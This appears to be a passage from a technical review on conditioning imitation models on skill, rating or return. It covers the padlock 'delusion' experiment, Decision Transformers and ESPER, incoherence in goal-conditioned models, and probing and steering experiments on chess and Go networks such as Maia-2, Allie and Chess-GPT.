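In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) produced the delusion in a network trained on recorded games in which simulated experts opened a padlock with 15 two-way switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five were random. The experts knew the whole code and always opened the lock on the first try, but the network could learn only the ten fixed settings. When it guessed the other five, it still predicted that the lock would open, as the lock always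 had for the experts.

They then trained the network further on its own attempts, labelled with whether the lock had really opened. This mostly corrected its predictions of success. The error in those predictions, measured by KL divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18, where zero means that two probability distributions are identical. The network's success rate at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

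Language models may make the same mistake with their own text. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that guesses a research paper was written by "Maxwell" and then treats the name in its own answer as evidence that Maxwell wrote it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text already settles the hidden fact. If the theory is right, a model playing an expert should stick to a wrong guess more firmly than one playing someone who is obviously guessing, but neither group tested this.

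Ortega and colleagues propose a repair that needs a live expert to show what they would have done in each situation the model reaches. They regard learning from recordings alone as an open problem, because recordings do not show what the expert knew. Later papers study more realistic kinds of hidden information. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates facts that only the expert sees from noise that affects both the actions and their results but is hidden even from the expert. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) allows these hidden factors to change during an episode. In an example from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), the expert controls its joints based on its torso's orientation, which the imitator cannot observe.

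### Conditioning on results instead of skill

A developer who has no skill ratings might try to get a weak agent by asking for a bad result. Suppose that in half of the training records the player takes a sure reward of 1. In the other half the player takes a gamble that pays 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays nothing. A model learns to predict the action and what follows, given the total reward, or return. The gamble's true chance of paying is 0.1 in every row of this table:

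| Return requested | Action | Chance of the gamble paying, as predicted by the model | Average reward if the model acts this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gamble | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | Sure reward | No gamble taken | 1 |
| 2 | Gamble | 1 | 0.2 |

When conditioned on a return of 0, the model predicts that the gamble is certain to lose. This correctly describes the records that ended with nothing, but it is wrong about the next gamble. A player who always gambles is weak, since the sure reward is five times better on average, but even that player should win one time in ten. The model should have predicted a weak player facing the same odds, but it predicted worse odds. Conditioning on the best result leads to the same action and the same average reward, but the model then predicts that the gamble is certain to win.

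The same would happen in chess if a developer conditioned a model on White losing the game rather than on White's rating. The model should then predict stronger replies from Black as well as weaker moves from White.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied this fault in Decision Transformers, networks that predict actions from a requested return. In one of their tests, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, and two gambles give varying rewards. Of the recorded episodes with a return of 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used a gamble whose average reward is −2.5. A model conditioned on a return of 1 copies these proportions, so its average return is −0.17. More data cannot help, because the model has already learned the proportions correctly.

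They proved that a model trained in this way, with unlimited data, can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if the outcome satisfies this condition:

p(next observation | history, action, outcome) = p(next observation | history, action)

This is the invariance equation with the outcome in place of the agent's skill. The proposed fix, ESPER, sorts the recorded episodes into groups so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help predict what the environment does next, then conditions the model on a group's average return. In the gamble example, the groups would be the players who took the sure reward, who average 1, and the gamblers, who average 0.2. Conditioning on 0.2 would produce a gambler who wins one time in ten.

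In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the model conditioned on returns won at most about 60% of the time. ESPER's model could be set to win from 30% to 80% of the time, so Paster and colleagues could make it play worse without also conditioning it on bad luck.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues express the requirement as two constraints on the conditioning variable z, which their method learns from the rest of each recorded episode:

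I(reward; z | history, action) = 0

I(next state; z | history, action) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another, so z must carry no information about how chance events will turn out. If both constraints hold and the model fits its data perfectly, the average return predicted for each z equals the average return the model achieves with that z. The proof splits each episode's probability into a factor for the agent and a factor for the world. Since z does not affect the world's factor, episodes recorded with a given z have the same probabilities as episodes the model generates with that z.

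This was tested on a choice between two slot machines. In one version, the better machine pays 90% of the time but only 10% of the recorded players choose it, while the other pays 10% of the time and 90% choose it. Half of the winning players had used each machine, so a model conditioned on winning chooses each one half the time. The constrained model performed close to the best possible level.

Yang and colleagues also found that the condition on outcomes is not enough if the model sees only the current situation. Suppose a player makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and the model is conditioned on the two matching. A model that can't see the first choice picks 0 or 1 at random the second time, so the choices differ half the time even when nothing in the environment is random.

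*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that copying successful episodes exactly never lowers the success rate, provided that "success" means what the developer wants. With the two slot machines, this copying raises the payout rate from 18% to 50%, still well short of 90%. Copying does harm when success is defined wrongly. In the gamble example, the recorded players average 0.6, and copying only those who earned 2 lowers this to 0.2. If each episode instead counts as a success with probability proportional to its return, as Russo recommends, the model takes the sure reward five times out of six and averages about 0.87.

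Even then, the model copies the successful players' actions but not their luck, so its predictions about the gamble are still wrong. Russo points out that this gap disappears when the consequences of actions are certain, as in text generation, where the chosen token is added to the text. This applies only to text the model writes itself, since a user's reply or a program's output can still depend on chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also lists near-certain consequences as one of three conditions for return conditioning to find the best policy, along with records that include expert behaviour and a single best action for each return.

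### Expecting weak play later

As with the attacked queen, a forecast about the world has to specify the action. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that a forecast that leaves the action out cannot correctly predict the result of each action when those results differ. In longer games, specifying only the next action is not enough, because the model fills in the later actions with the behaviour of the agents it was trained on.

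Douglas and colleagues call the resulting fault predictor-policy incoherence. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the later choices, and every other sequence loses. The model trains on players who choose at random and is then conditioned on winning.

A random player who starts with a diamond chooses two more only a quarter of the time. Starting with a heart is therefore twice as common among the winners, so the conditioned model starts with a diamond only one time in three. When it does, it always chooses two more, because every winner who started with a diamond did. The model could therefore win every game by starting with a diamond, but it wins only two thirds of them. It has learned the payoff of every sequence correctly, but it chooses its first card as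 if a random player would choose the later ones.

Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, describe the fault as a confusion between two questions: which actions lead to success if the agents in the training data make the later choices, and which lead to success if the player makes those choices. The conditioned model finds the first set of actions, but a player who wants to win needs the second.

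A model that faithfully imitates a weak player is right to predict weak play later in the game. A 1000-rated player may be right to avoid a line that requires six precise moves, and a model that will play the whole game at that rating should predict this caution. The prediction of weak play becomes wrong when a stronger agent takes over. If a user raises the rating from 1000 to 2000 halfway through a game, the earlier moves will have suited a weaker player than the one who finishes the game.

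Retraining the model on its own games removes the incoherence. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeatedly conditioning the model on success and retraining it on the games it plays leads to optimal play, as long as the model starts with some chance of taking every action. In the card game, the odds of starting with a diamond go from 1:2 to 1:1 after one round of retraining, then to 2:1 and 4:1 after the next two rounds.

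A test of this idea used a small transformer trained on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The opponent moved at random, and a win scored 1 and a draw ½. When conditioned on winning and moving first, the model averaged 0.71. This rose to 0.82 after one round of training on its own games and 0.83 after two. When moving second, it improved from 0.62 to 0.68.

These gains are weaker evidence about incoherence than they appear. Conditioning on victory against a random opponent also means conditioning on the opponent's blunders, so some of the improvement may come from correcting the model's expectation of good luck. The divergence between the conditioned and unconditioned models also did not fall steadily. For the first player, it fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. Douglas and colleagues had predicted that play would improve, but that incoherence would fall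 only in the long run.

Karwowski and Douglas obtained clearer results by calculating the policies exactly in 140 small, randomly generated decision problems. They defined a policy's incoherence as its distance from the policy one would choose given how the original policy acts later. Over four rounds of conditioning, average reward rose as incoherence fell, with a correlation of about 0.98 between reward and coherence. They did not test trained networks, but they suggested chess as a next step because researchers can control which games a model learns from.

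Under their definition, a weak agent can be coherent. For example, an agent that chooses noisily is coherent if it correctly accounts for the noise in its own later moves. This matters when simulating a beginner, because retraining on wins would remove the beginner's weakness along with any incoherence. The padlock network needed only accurate feedback about whether the lock had opened to correct its incoherence, and its skill hardly changed.

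Incoherence also does no harm unless it changes which action looks best. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) notes that when a model's current predictions disagree with those it will report after an update, even a large discrepancy barely affects the choice if it is nearly the same for every option. In the card game, only one option has a discrepancy. The model values a first diamond at ¼ instead of 1 but still values a first heart at ½, so it ranks the heart above the diamond instead of below it.

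Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could preserve such faults to limit what a powerful model's simulated agents can do. But an agent limited in this way could mislead an evaluator. The card-playing model, for example, plays the wrong first card two times out of three, although it has learned every payoff in the game.

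## How chess and Go models are conditioned on a player's rating

The card-playing model represents every payoff but plays the wrong card, and a chess or Go network that imitates a weak player may likewise represent more than its moves show. What it represents depends partly on where the player's rating enters the network. For a given position, only what the network computes after that point can vary with the rating.

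### Maia: a separate network for each rating band

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues built Maia by training nine networks, based on the design of the chess engine Leela, to predict human moves. There is one network for each 100-point rating band from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Each learned from 12 million games between players in its own band, according to Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020). Maia does not use search, so its prediction is the network's highest-ranked move.

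Maia's nine networks have the same design and the same source of games but share no weights. None of them takes the rating as an input, so a user goes from 1100 to 1900 by loading different weights. Maia is therefore not conditioned in the sense used here.

Each network best predicts the moves of players rated near its own band. The lowest accuracy was 46%, when the 1900 network predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, and the highest was over 52%. In one recorded game, White could push a pawn to b6, attacking the black queen, or capture with it on a6. The push is tempting but gives away most of White's advantage. The networks for 1100 to 1400 predict the push, which White played, and those for 1500 to 1900 predict the capture.

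### Maia-2: a rating added to the attention queries

Tang and colleagues replaced the nine networks with one. Its first stage, the position encoder, is a stack of 12 convolutional blocks that turns the board into eight feature maps, each with one number per square. The encoder receives the pieces, the side to move, and the castling and en passant rights, but not the ratings. Two attention blocks then combine the feature maps with both players' ratings.

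Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a vector of 128 numbers for each. It therefore can't distinguish a 2000-rated player from a 2800-rated one.

Attention computes a query, a key and a value from each feature map. The better a query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value goes into the result. Maia-2 adds the ratings to the queries:

Q* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o) W*

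Here Q contains the original queries, and e_a and e_o are the rating vectors of the player to move and the opponent. The symbol ⊕ joins them end to end, and the learned matrix W* converts the result to the length of a query. Each attention head then computes:

softmax(Q* Kᵀ / √d) V

K and V contain the keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

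Because the rating adds the same vector to every query, it changes each key's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the query. Suppose two feature maps have equal scores, so each has a weight of ½. If the rating raises the first map's score by 1.1, the odds in its favour are multiplied by e^1.1, or about 3, and the weights become about ¾ and ¼, while the contents of the two maps stay the same.

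This separation holds only in the first attention block. That block's output depends on the rating, and the second block computes its queries, keys and values from it. As Jiao and colleagues point out, the final layer, which converts the result into moves, is the same for all ratings and has no rating input. But the information it receives may already have changed with the rating.

### Allie and Maia-3: a line from weak to strong

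Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, treat a chess game as a text in which each move is a token. Their model, Allie, reads two rating tokens and then the moves. A separate token for every rating would leave few games for each, and would lose the information that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000. Allie instead learns one vector for a "weak" player and one for a "strong" player, and blends them for a rating k:

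e_k = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong

In Allie, the weak vector stands for 500 and the strong one for 3000, so γ = (3000 − k)/2500. Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) present in *Chessformer*, uses the same formula with the ends at 0 and 5000:

γ = (5000 − k)/5000

For a player rated 1100, γ is 3900/5000, or 0.78, so the rating vector is 78% the weak vector and 22% the strong one. For a player rated 2500, γ is 0.50. Allie's weights for the same two ratings are 0.76 and 0.20. The percentages do not measure ability, because training adjusts the weak and strong vectors until the points between them give good predictions.

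Blending always places the input for a 1500 rating between those for 1400 and 1600, but the model's behaviour may not change steadily with rating because its later layers are nonlinear.

Maia-3 represents the board as 64 tokens, one per square. Each token starts with 96 numbers for the piece on that square now and in the seven previous positions, followed by 128 numbers for each player's rating. No part of the network therefore processes the position without the rating. The same is true of Allie, where every move token can draw on the rating tokens from the first layer. If either model represents the position in the same way at every rating, it learned to do so in training, because the design does not enforce it.

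Both models also receive earlier moves or positions, which carry information about skill, as Karvonen's experiment showed. Monroe and colleagues found that this history helped most at low ratings, and they suggest that it provides information about the player. If a user sets the rating to 1100 after twenty excellent moves, the rating and the history give the model conflicting evidence about how strong a player to imitate.

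### Rank and year in Go

Go players have ranks instead of Elo ratings, with kyu ranks for weaker players and dan ranks for stronger ones. *Extra Networks* describes a network released in July 2024 for the open-source Go engine KataGo. The network predicts human moves at different ranks and in different periods, and it can also predict moves in handicap games. *Matilda* (2026) treats this network as the Go counterpart of Maia-3 and builds on both.

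For professional games, the user can set the historical year. A professional of the 1950s had never seen openings that became popular later, but was still a strong player. Setting an early year is therefore more like asking a model to imitate a pupil who has not learned fractions than like setting a low rating.

The year a game was played can also indicate which rules applied. Professional Go games of the 1950s usually gave White fewer compensation points for moving second than games do now, which affects who is winning. A researcher who varies the year should keep those points fixed.

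KataGo suggests using the network to choose which mistakes a pupil should review. Of two equally large mistakes, one may be less important to review because even somewhat stronger players would usually make it. Identifying such mistakes requires comparing the network's predictions for several ranks in the same position.

Chen, Shih and Wu (2025), in *Strength Estimation and Human-like Strength Adjustment in Games*, keep the target rank out of the network altogether. Their network outputs move probabilities, a winning chance and a strength score. They trained it on 495,000 Go games from 11 ranks, so that moves by stronger players receive higher strength scores on average. At each step, their search follows the move with the highest value of:

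Q + c × (P − c₁ × δ) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the move's estimated value, P is the network's probability for it, and c and c₁ are constants. The target rank enters only through δ, the gap between the strength score of the line being searched and the score typical of that rank, so the network evaluates a given position the same way for every target rank. Q can still change with the target rank because it averages over the positions the search visits.

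This method matched 51.33% of human moves, compared with 42.56% for the best earlier method. But it has not been tested on beginners, because Chen and colleagues excluded players below 5 kyu, whose ranks change too quickly to be reliable labels.

### UniMaia: a rating written in words

*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) conditions a chess network on a written prompt, which can give the players' ratings, describe their skill or name an opening. It freezes the weights of a Leela network trained for strong play. A language model converts the prompt into vectors, and a side branch uses them to compute a correction that is added to each Leela layer's output before the next layer receives it. The corrections start at zero, so the system initially plays like Leela. Training on human games then adjusts the side branch and part of the language model.

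The prompt cannot change Leela's weights or its initial encoding of the board, but it can affect every layer after that. When the prompt gives a rating far below those in the training games, UniMaia partly reverts to stronger play, so lowering the rating doesn't always weaken its play. Siu and Istead attribute this to the frozen network and the shortage of games at such ratings.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also noticeably change the model's moves, even when the stated rating is the same. A comparison between ratings should therefore keep the rest of the prompt the same.

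### Legal moves

A program can guarantee legal play with a mask, which sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. Maia and KataGo's network both run inside engines whose ordinary rule code applies such a mask, so their legal play at a low rating is no evidence about what either network has learned.

The output format can also exclude some illegal moves. Allie chooses from a fixed list of 1,968 moves and UniMaia from 1,858, and each list contains only moves that some piece could make in some position. Maia-3 scores all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of a starting square and a destination. Only 1,792 of these pairs match a queen's or knight's move, and no piece can make the others. Monroe and colleagues describe no mask or separate legality task, so Maia-3 apparently learns which pairs to avoid from the games alone. Most of UniMaia's legal play comes from Leela.

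Maia-2 is also trained to list the legal moves in a position. It predicts this list from the output of the attention blocks, which already depends on the rating. The correct list is the same at every rating, so training penalises the network whenever a change of rating makes the list less accurate. This explicitly encourages the network to keep one piece of world knowledge fixed. In the design that Tang and colleagues describe, the model does not use the list to filter its predicted moves.

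Allie learned the rules from game records alone. Zhang and colleagues measured how well it did on human games and on games made up of random legal moves:

| Positions | First choice is legal | Total probability of illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Human games, king in check | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Random games | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| Random games, king in check | 96.6% | 4.1% |

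If a program samples moves from Allie's probabilities without masking illegal ones, a 0.2% chance of an illegal move each turn means that it would attempt one in about 8% of games over 40 moves. These failures occur mostly in positions that are unlike the training games and have few legal moves.

*Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of chess language models, which have to infer which moves are legal from patterns in the games. It trains its models further with a reward for legal moves, while their choice among those moves still follows what they learned from each grandmaster's games.

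Zhang and colleagues did not break these rates down by rating, so we can't tell from them whether Allie is more likely to play illegal moves when it imitates a beginner. A direct test would be to give Allie the same positions at ratings of 600 and 2500 and add up the probability it assigns to illegal moves at each rating, before applying any mask.

### How steadily behaviour changes

Tang and colleagues call a model monotonic on a position if the probability it gives the correct move rises with every increase in rating. In a sample of 100,000 positions, Maia was monotonic on about 1% and Maia-2 on 27%. Maia's nine probabilities for each position come from separate networks, one per rating level. If their order were random, they would rise at every step in only one of 362,880 positions. The networks have therefore learned the same general trend, but differences between them interrupt it in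 nearly every position.

In 73% of positions, Maia-2's probability of playing the correct move still falls at some point as the rating rises. Some of these falls may be accurate, because the correct move is sometimes the natural one and a slightly better player may try something cleverer. Tang and colleagues chose to encourage smooth changes but not to enforce them.

A position is transitional if the model chooses a worse move up to some rating and the best move at every rating above it. About 17% of positions were transitional for Maia and 22% for Maia-2. This difference is harder to interpret, because a position is not transitional if the model finds the best move at every rating or at none. Jiao and colleagues' million positions are all transitional, and in each the move chosen at the lowest rating lowers the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

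One chess puzzle, rated 1500, has a checkmate in one move. Maia-2's probability for the mating move rises from 0.22 when the model is conditioned on a rating of 1100 to 0.45 at 1900, and the move becomes its first choice at 1500. Among the separate Maia networks, the one for 1100 plays the mate and the one for 1700 misses it, so on this puzzle they would mislead a pupil about how players improve.

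Maia-2's top choice of move usually stays the same when the rating changes. Changing the player's own rating alters at most 22% of its top choices, or about nine moves in a game of 40, and changing the opponent's rating alters at most 6%, or about two moves. These figures exclude cases where the probabilities shift but the top move stays the same.

### Accuracy and playing strength

Monroe and colleagues compared the models on 884,049 positions from online blitz games, leaving out the opening moves and positions where a player was short of time:

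| Model | Parameters | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 92 million in total | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

Siu and Istead did not test Maia-3. On their version of the blitz benchmark, UniMaia predicted 55.5% of moves, Allie 56.4% and Maia-2 52.3%. When the information about the game came in varied written prompts, UniMaia predicted 55.9% and Allie 53.9%. Allie can't read such prompts, so the gap partly reflects what information each model received.

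A newer model outperforms Maia-3 by taking the players' clocks into account. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports a lead of 1.34 percentage points on 1.49 million positions, and of 4.92 points when the player is nearly out of time. The second comparison is less fair because Maia-3's training left out positions with little time remaining. Still, a rating doesn't fully describe the imitated agent, since a strong player with five seconds left may overlook something a weaker player with five minutes would see.

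When a model imitates weak players, its prediction accuracy is a poor measure of what it has learned. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy levels off at around 50% for low and intermediate ratings, and that making the model larger improves accuracy several times more for strong players than for weaker ones. They suggest that weak play is simple to model but inconsistent. If so, one network could have learned far more chess than another and still predict beginners' moves hardly any better.

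Setting a rating also doesn't ensure that the model plays at that strength. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 7,483 online games between several systems and 2,412 people. One system, a version of Allie without search, was conditioned on each opponent's rating. It performed at 1134 against players rated about 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated about 2500. Adding a search that examined more continuations in positions where people would think longer raised the second figure to 2528. Conditioning on a high rating made the network imitate strong players, but it could not find all of their moves without calculating ahead.

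### Why one network can share knowledge across ratings

Separately trained networks are not guaranteed to learn the same facts. Suppose a stalemate trick occurs once in 100,000 games. Each Maia network would see about 120 examples. One network trained on all nine sets of games would see about 1,080, and what it learned from the stronger players' games could help it predict the weaker players' games too. If the separate network for players rated 1100 fails to respond to the trick, it may be imitating players who overlook it, or it may never have learned it.

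Comparing the insides of separate networks is also difficult. If we reorder the units in a layer and move their connections with them, every prediction stays the same, so two networks can store the same knowledge in different places. A probe that finds an attacked queen in the 1100 network may not work on the 1900 network. Researchers would need a new probe for each network, and any difference between the results could come from the training run instead of the rating.

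A single network conditioned on rating uses the same weights at every rating. In Maia-2, the position encoder's output for a given board is also the same, so any fact about the board that a probe can decode from that output is available at every rating.

A single network can still treat weak and strong players separately in the layers after the rating enters. For example, some units in those layers could respond to an attack on the queen only when the rating is high. Using one set of weights for all ratings therefore lets the network share knowledge across them, but doesn't guarantee that it uses that knowledge, or even computes it, at every rating.

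Maia has separate networks for 1400 and 1500, so when its 1500 network chooses the capture on a6 over b6, we learn nothing about what its 1400 network contains. If a single network conditioned on rating finds the capture at 1500 but not at 1400, the weights needed to find it are present at both ratings. But we can't tell from its moves alone how much of that calculation it still does at 1400.

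## What changes inside a chess model when its rating is lowered

Researchers have to examine a network's activations to learn how much it still computes about a position at a low rating. Jiao and colleagues did this for Maia-2 to find out whether a lower rating reduces what the network encodes about the position or changes how it uses that information to choose a move.

### Positions where the rating decides the move

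Jiao and colleagues ran Maia-2 at all 11 of its rating settings on Lichess positions that already had engine evaluations. They found 2.28 million transitional positions, where the network's choice changes once, from a worse move to the best one, as the rating rises. They kept the 1,147,280 of these in which the move chosen at the lowest setting is a blunder.

Because of how these positions were selected, Maia-2 is wrong in all of them at the lowest setting (below 1100) and right in all of them at the highest (2000 and above). They are useful for finding out what a rating changes, but they aren't typical, since Maia-2's first choice usually stays the same when the rating changes.

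Jiao and colleagues then wrote programs that check whether each of 172 concepts is present on a board. Of these, 128 are threats to particular squares, with two concepts for each of the 64 squares. One is present if the player to move has a piece there with more attackers than defenders, and the other is present if the opponent does. The remaining 44 concepts include forks (one piece attacks two more valuable ones), pins (a piece shields its own king from attack), and simple facts such as whether a player has two bishops.

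The definitions are exact but narrow. If a bishop attacks a queen defended by a pawn, the square concept does not register a threat because there is one attacker and one defender. Yet giving up a queen for a bishop usually loses the game. A separate concept, whether a player can capture the enemy queen, covers this case.

The concepts matter for these moves. In 93.6% of the selected positions, the move chosen at low ratings fails to address at least one concept that the move chosen at high ratings addresses.

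### Reading the concepts at every rating

Jiao and colleagues trained 3,784 linear probes on Maia-2, one for each concept at each rating setting after each of the model's two attention blocks. Half of the positions for each probe contained the concept, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On new positions, the probes were right 96.0% of the time after the first block and 95.9% after the second. For the average concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across ratings was only 0.57 percentage points.

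Training a new probe for each rating could hide changes in how the network represents a concept. If the network encoded an attack in different activations at 1100 than at 2000, each probe would fit the activations at its own rating, and accuracy could stay high at both. Jiao and colleagues therefore tested each probe, without retraining it, on activations from the other ten settings. Average accuracy fell by only about 0.4 points. The loss was greatest between the two ends of the scale, where probes trained at the highest setting were about 93% accurate at the lowest. The representation of these concepts shifts a little with the rating, but a probe can decode them in nearly the same way at every setting.

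Jiao and colleagues checked whether the probes, though accurate on average, fail in exactly the positions where Maia-2 goes wrong. They compared probe accuracy with the share of best moves on the same positions, all of which contained the concept in question. The probes stayed close to perfect at every rating, while the share of best moves rose steeply as the rating increased.

A probe that is 96% accurate on a test set split evenly between positions with and without a concept can still give mostly false detections when the concept is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 ordinary positions contain a certain fork, and that the probe is wrong 4% of the time whether or not the fork is there. It would find about 19 of the 20 real forks and report about 39 that don't exist. This doesn't affect the comparison between ratings, but it means the probes don't show near-perfect knowledge of the board at any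 rating.

Maia-2's design also makes some of this stability likely, because its encoder never receives the rating. Once the encoder has detected a concept such as an attack, that information stays in the residual stream, and a low rating can reduce it only if a later attention block cancels it or drowns it out.

Maia-3 would be a harder test, because the rating can affect every layer. Tang and colleagues now recommend Maia-3 over Maia-2 for new projects, and the same 172 concepts could be used for both models.

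### Recovering the stronger move

The probes show that Maia-2 encodes the concepts at low ratings. To test whether that information is enough to support better moves, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the output layer, which holds about 1.9 million weights, or 8.2% of the model's total. They left the rest of the network unchanged, so the internal state for any given position and rating stayed the same.

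For each of 71 concepts, Jiao and colleagues trained a separate output layer to give the best move at all 11 of Maia-2's rating settings. They used a position only if the concept was present, the best move dealt with it, and the move chosen at the lowest setting was a blunder that failed to deal with it. They left out the other 101 concepts, which each had fewer than 500 such positions. The table shows how often Maia-2 then chose the best move in new positions of the same kind. It also includes a second experiment, in which they amplified some of the network's internal features instead of training new layers.

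| Rating | Original network | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The lowest band combines two settings, below 1100 and 1100–1199. Maia-2 is always wrong at the first, so the 14.4% must come entirely from the second. If the two settings count equally, the original network finds the best move about 29% of the time at the second setting.

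Retraining reduced the difference between the lowest and highest bands from 75 points to about 8. At the ratings where the original network chose a worse move, it failed to deal with the concept 93.7% of the time. With the new output layers, the failure rate fell to 4.1% and the blunder rate from 52.5% to 8.0%.

A calculation with two numbers shows how a network can encode an attack perfectly and still ignore it. Let t be 1 if the queen is under attack and 0 if it isn't. Let r be 1 at a high rating and 0 at a low one. Suppose the network moves the queen whenever this score is positive:

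2t + 2r − 3

Suppose a network moves its queen when 2t + 2r − 3 is positive, where t is 1 if the queen is attacked and 0 otherwise, and r is 1 at a high rating and 0 at a low one. When the queen is attacked, the score is 1 at the high rating, so the queen moves, and −1 at the low rating, so it stays. A probe that reads t is always right about whether the queen is attacked, at both ratings. If we replace the formula with 2t − 1, the network saves the queen at both ratings, although t and r have not changed.

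Maia-2's actual output layer has no rating input, so the state that reaches it must differ whenever the model chooses different moves at 1100 and 2000. The probes showed little difference in the 172 concepts, so most of what changes the move lies elsewhere in the state. Jiao and colleagues say that retraining the output layer shows what the low-rating states can support, but not where in the network the original weakening happens.

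They also trained output layers only on states from the highest setting. Maia-2 already chooses the right move in all of these states, so the training could mainly make the network more confident. These layers still found the best move 80.0% of the time when used at the lowest ratings. In the example, this is like raising the weight on t until an attack is enough to move the queen without r.

### What the retrained layers had to be told

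Each retrained layer learned from positions where responding to one concept was always right. For instance, the training positions for threats to a piece on e4 never included one where the best plan was to abandon that piece and give checkmate elsewhere. The layer could therefore do well in training partly by learning to respond to every threat on e4.

A comparison by Jiao and colleagues suggests that something like this happened. They applied each retrained layer to positions selected for other concepts. From the second rating band upwards, these layers chose the best move less often on average than the original network did. They take this as evidence that retraining brought out knowledge of a specific concept and did not produce a generally stronger player. No single retrained layer has therefore been shown to turn the 1100-rated imitation into a strong player.

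A chess position usually contains several threats, and part of a player's skill is judging which of them matters. Retraining the layers did not test this judgement, because the training positions were already chosen for a particular kind of problem. The low-rating states contain enough information to find the best move once the kind of problem is known, but they may contain less information about which problem matters most.

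Selection alone doesn't explain the result. Knowing that the piece on e4 is in danger leaves many possible moves, since the player can defend it or move it to any of several squares. An output layer must get a good deal of detail from the state it receives to be right more than 80% of the time.

### Amplifying the network's own features

The second experiment did not change any weights. Jiao and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs turned 1,024 activations into 16,384 features. For each concept, they found the features that best distinguished positions with the concept from positions without it. They then multiplied up to 20 of these features by a factor between 2 and 20 and converted the result back into activations.

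In the two-number example, this is like changing t from 1 to 2. At a low rating, the score becomes 4 + 0 − 3 = 1, and the network saves the queen.

Amplifying the right features raised the share of best moves in the lowest band from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying randomly chosen features raised it only to 16.3%, so disturbing the network in a general way can't explain the gain. But amplification closed only about two fifths of the gap that retraining closed in that band. The intervention is also cruder, because it adds the same change to all eight tokens in which Maia-2 stores the position.

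This experiment doesn't completely separate encoding from use. After the amplification, the original probes were on average 0.86 percentage points more accurate, so the concepts had become slightly easier to read. Jiao and colleagues had decided to treat the encoding as unchanged if accuracy moved by less than one point in either direction, and the 90% confidence interval, 0.73 to 0.98, fell just within that margin. A change that small is unlikely to account for a gain of 28 points in best moves. But as with the retrained layers, the researchers chose which concept to strengthen in each position.

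### A network that infers the rating

Chess-GPT, which Karvonen trained on written game moves, is given no rating and has to estimate one from the moves so far. A run of poor moves can therefore weaken its play even when no one has requested weaker play.

The larger version of Chess-GPT scored 69.6% against Stockfish at the lowest level in games from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% when the games began with 20 random moves. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen suggests that the score fell because strong players don't open a game with 20 random moves, so a good predictor should expect more bad moves to follow. His skill probe supports this explanation over the alternative that the network had memorised common patterns and could not cope with strange positions, as it classified the players in 99.4% of the randomly started games as weak.

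Adding the difference between the network's activations for strong and weak players multiplied the score in these games by 2.6, which reversed about half of the drop caused by the random opening. The rest of the drop may reflect real trouble with unfamiliar positions, or a better intervention might recover more of it. From the normal starting position, the same method raised the score only slightly, to 72.3%. Karvonen's explanation is that the network was already playing about as well as it could, because the players in its training games had an average rating of 1690, which is above its own strength.

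In one version of the experiment, he added a vector taken from the skill probe only at layers 13 to 15 of the 16, and the score still rose to 42.2%. For any given sequence of moves, the activations up to layer 12, where the network's representation of the board becomes accurate, were therefore the same with and without the vector. The network played much better from the same representation of the board, a result similar to Maia-2's with a retrained output layer.

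Unlike Maia-2, Chess-GPT has no stage that its designers shielded from the rating, so every layer can use clues about the players' strength. This makes it a good model for testing whether the board representation stays equally accurate for weak and strong players, but Karvonen reports his board probes' accuracy only for all games together. Weak players' games also contain stranger positions, so a fair test would have to change the model's estimate of the players' skill while keeping the moves the same.

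### Judgements about who is better

Two years before Jiao and colleagues' study, Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2 and got a result that seems to contradict it. They used 500,000 positions to compare the network's state just before and just after the attention blocks at different ratings. After the attention blocks, some chess concepts were easier to read at high ratings than at low ones.

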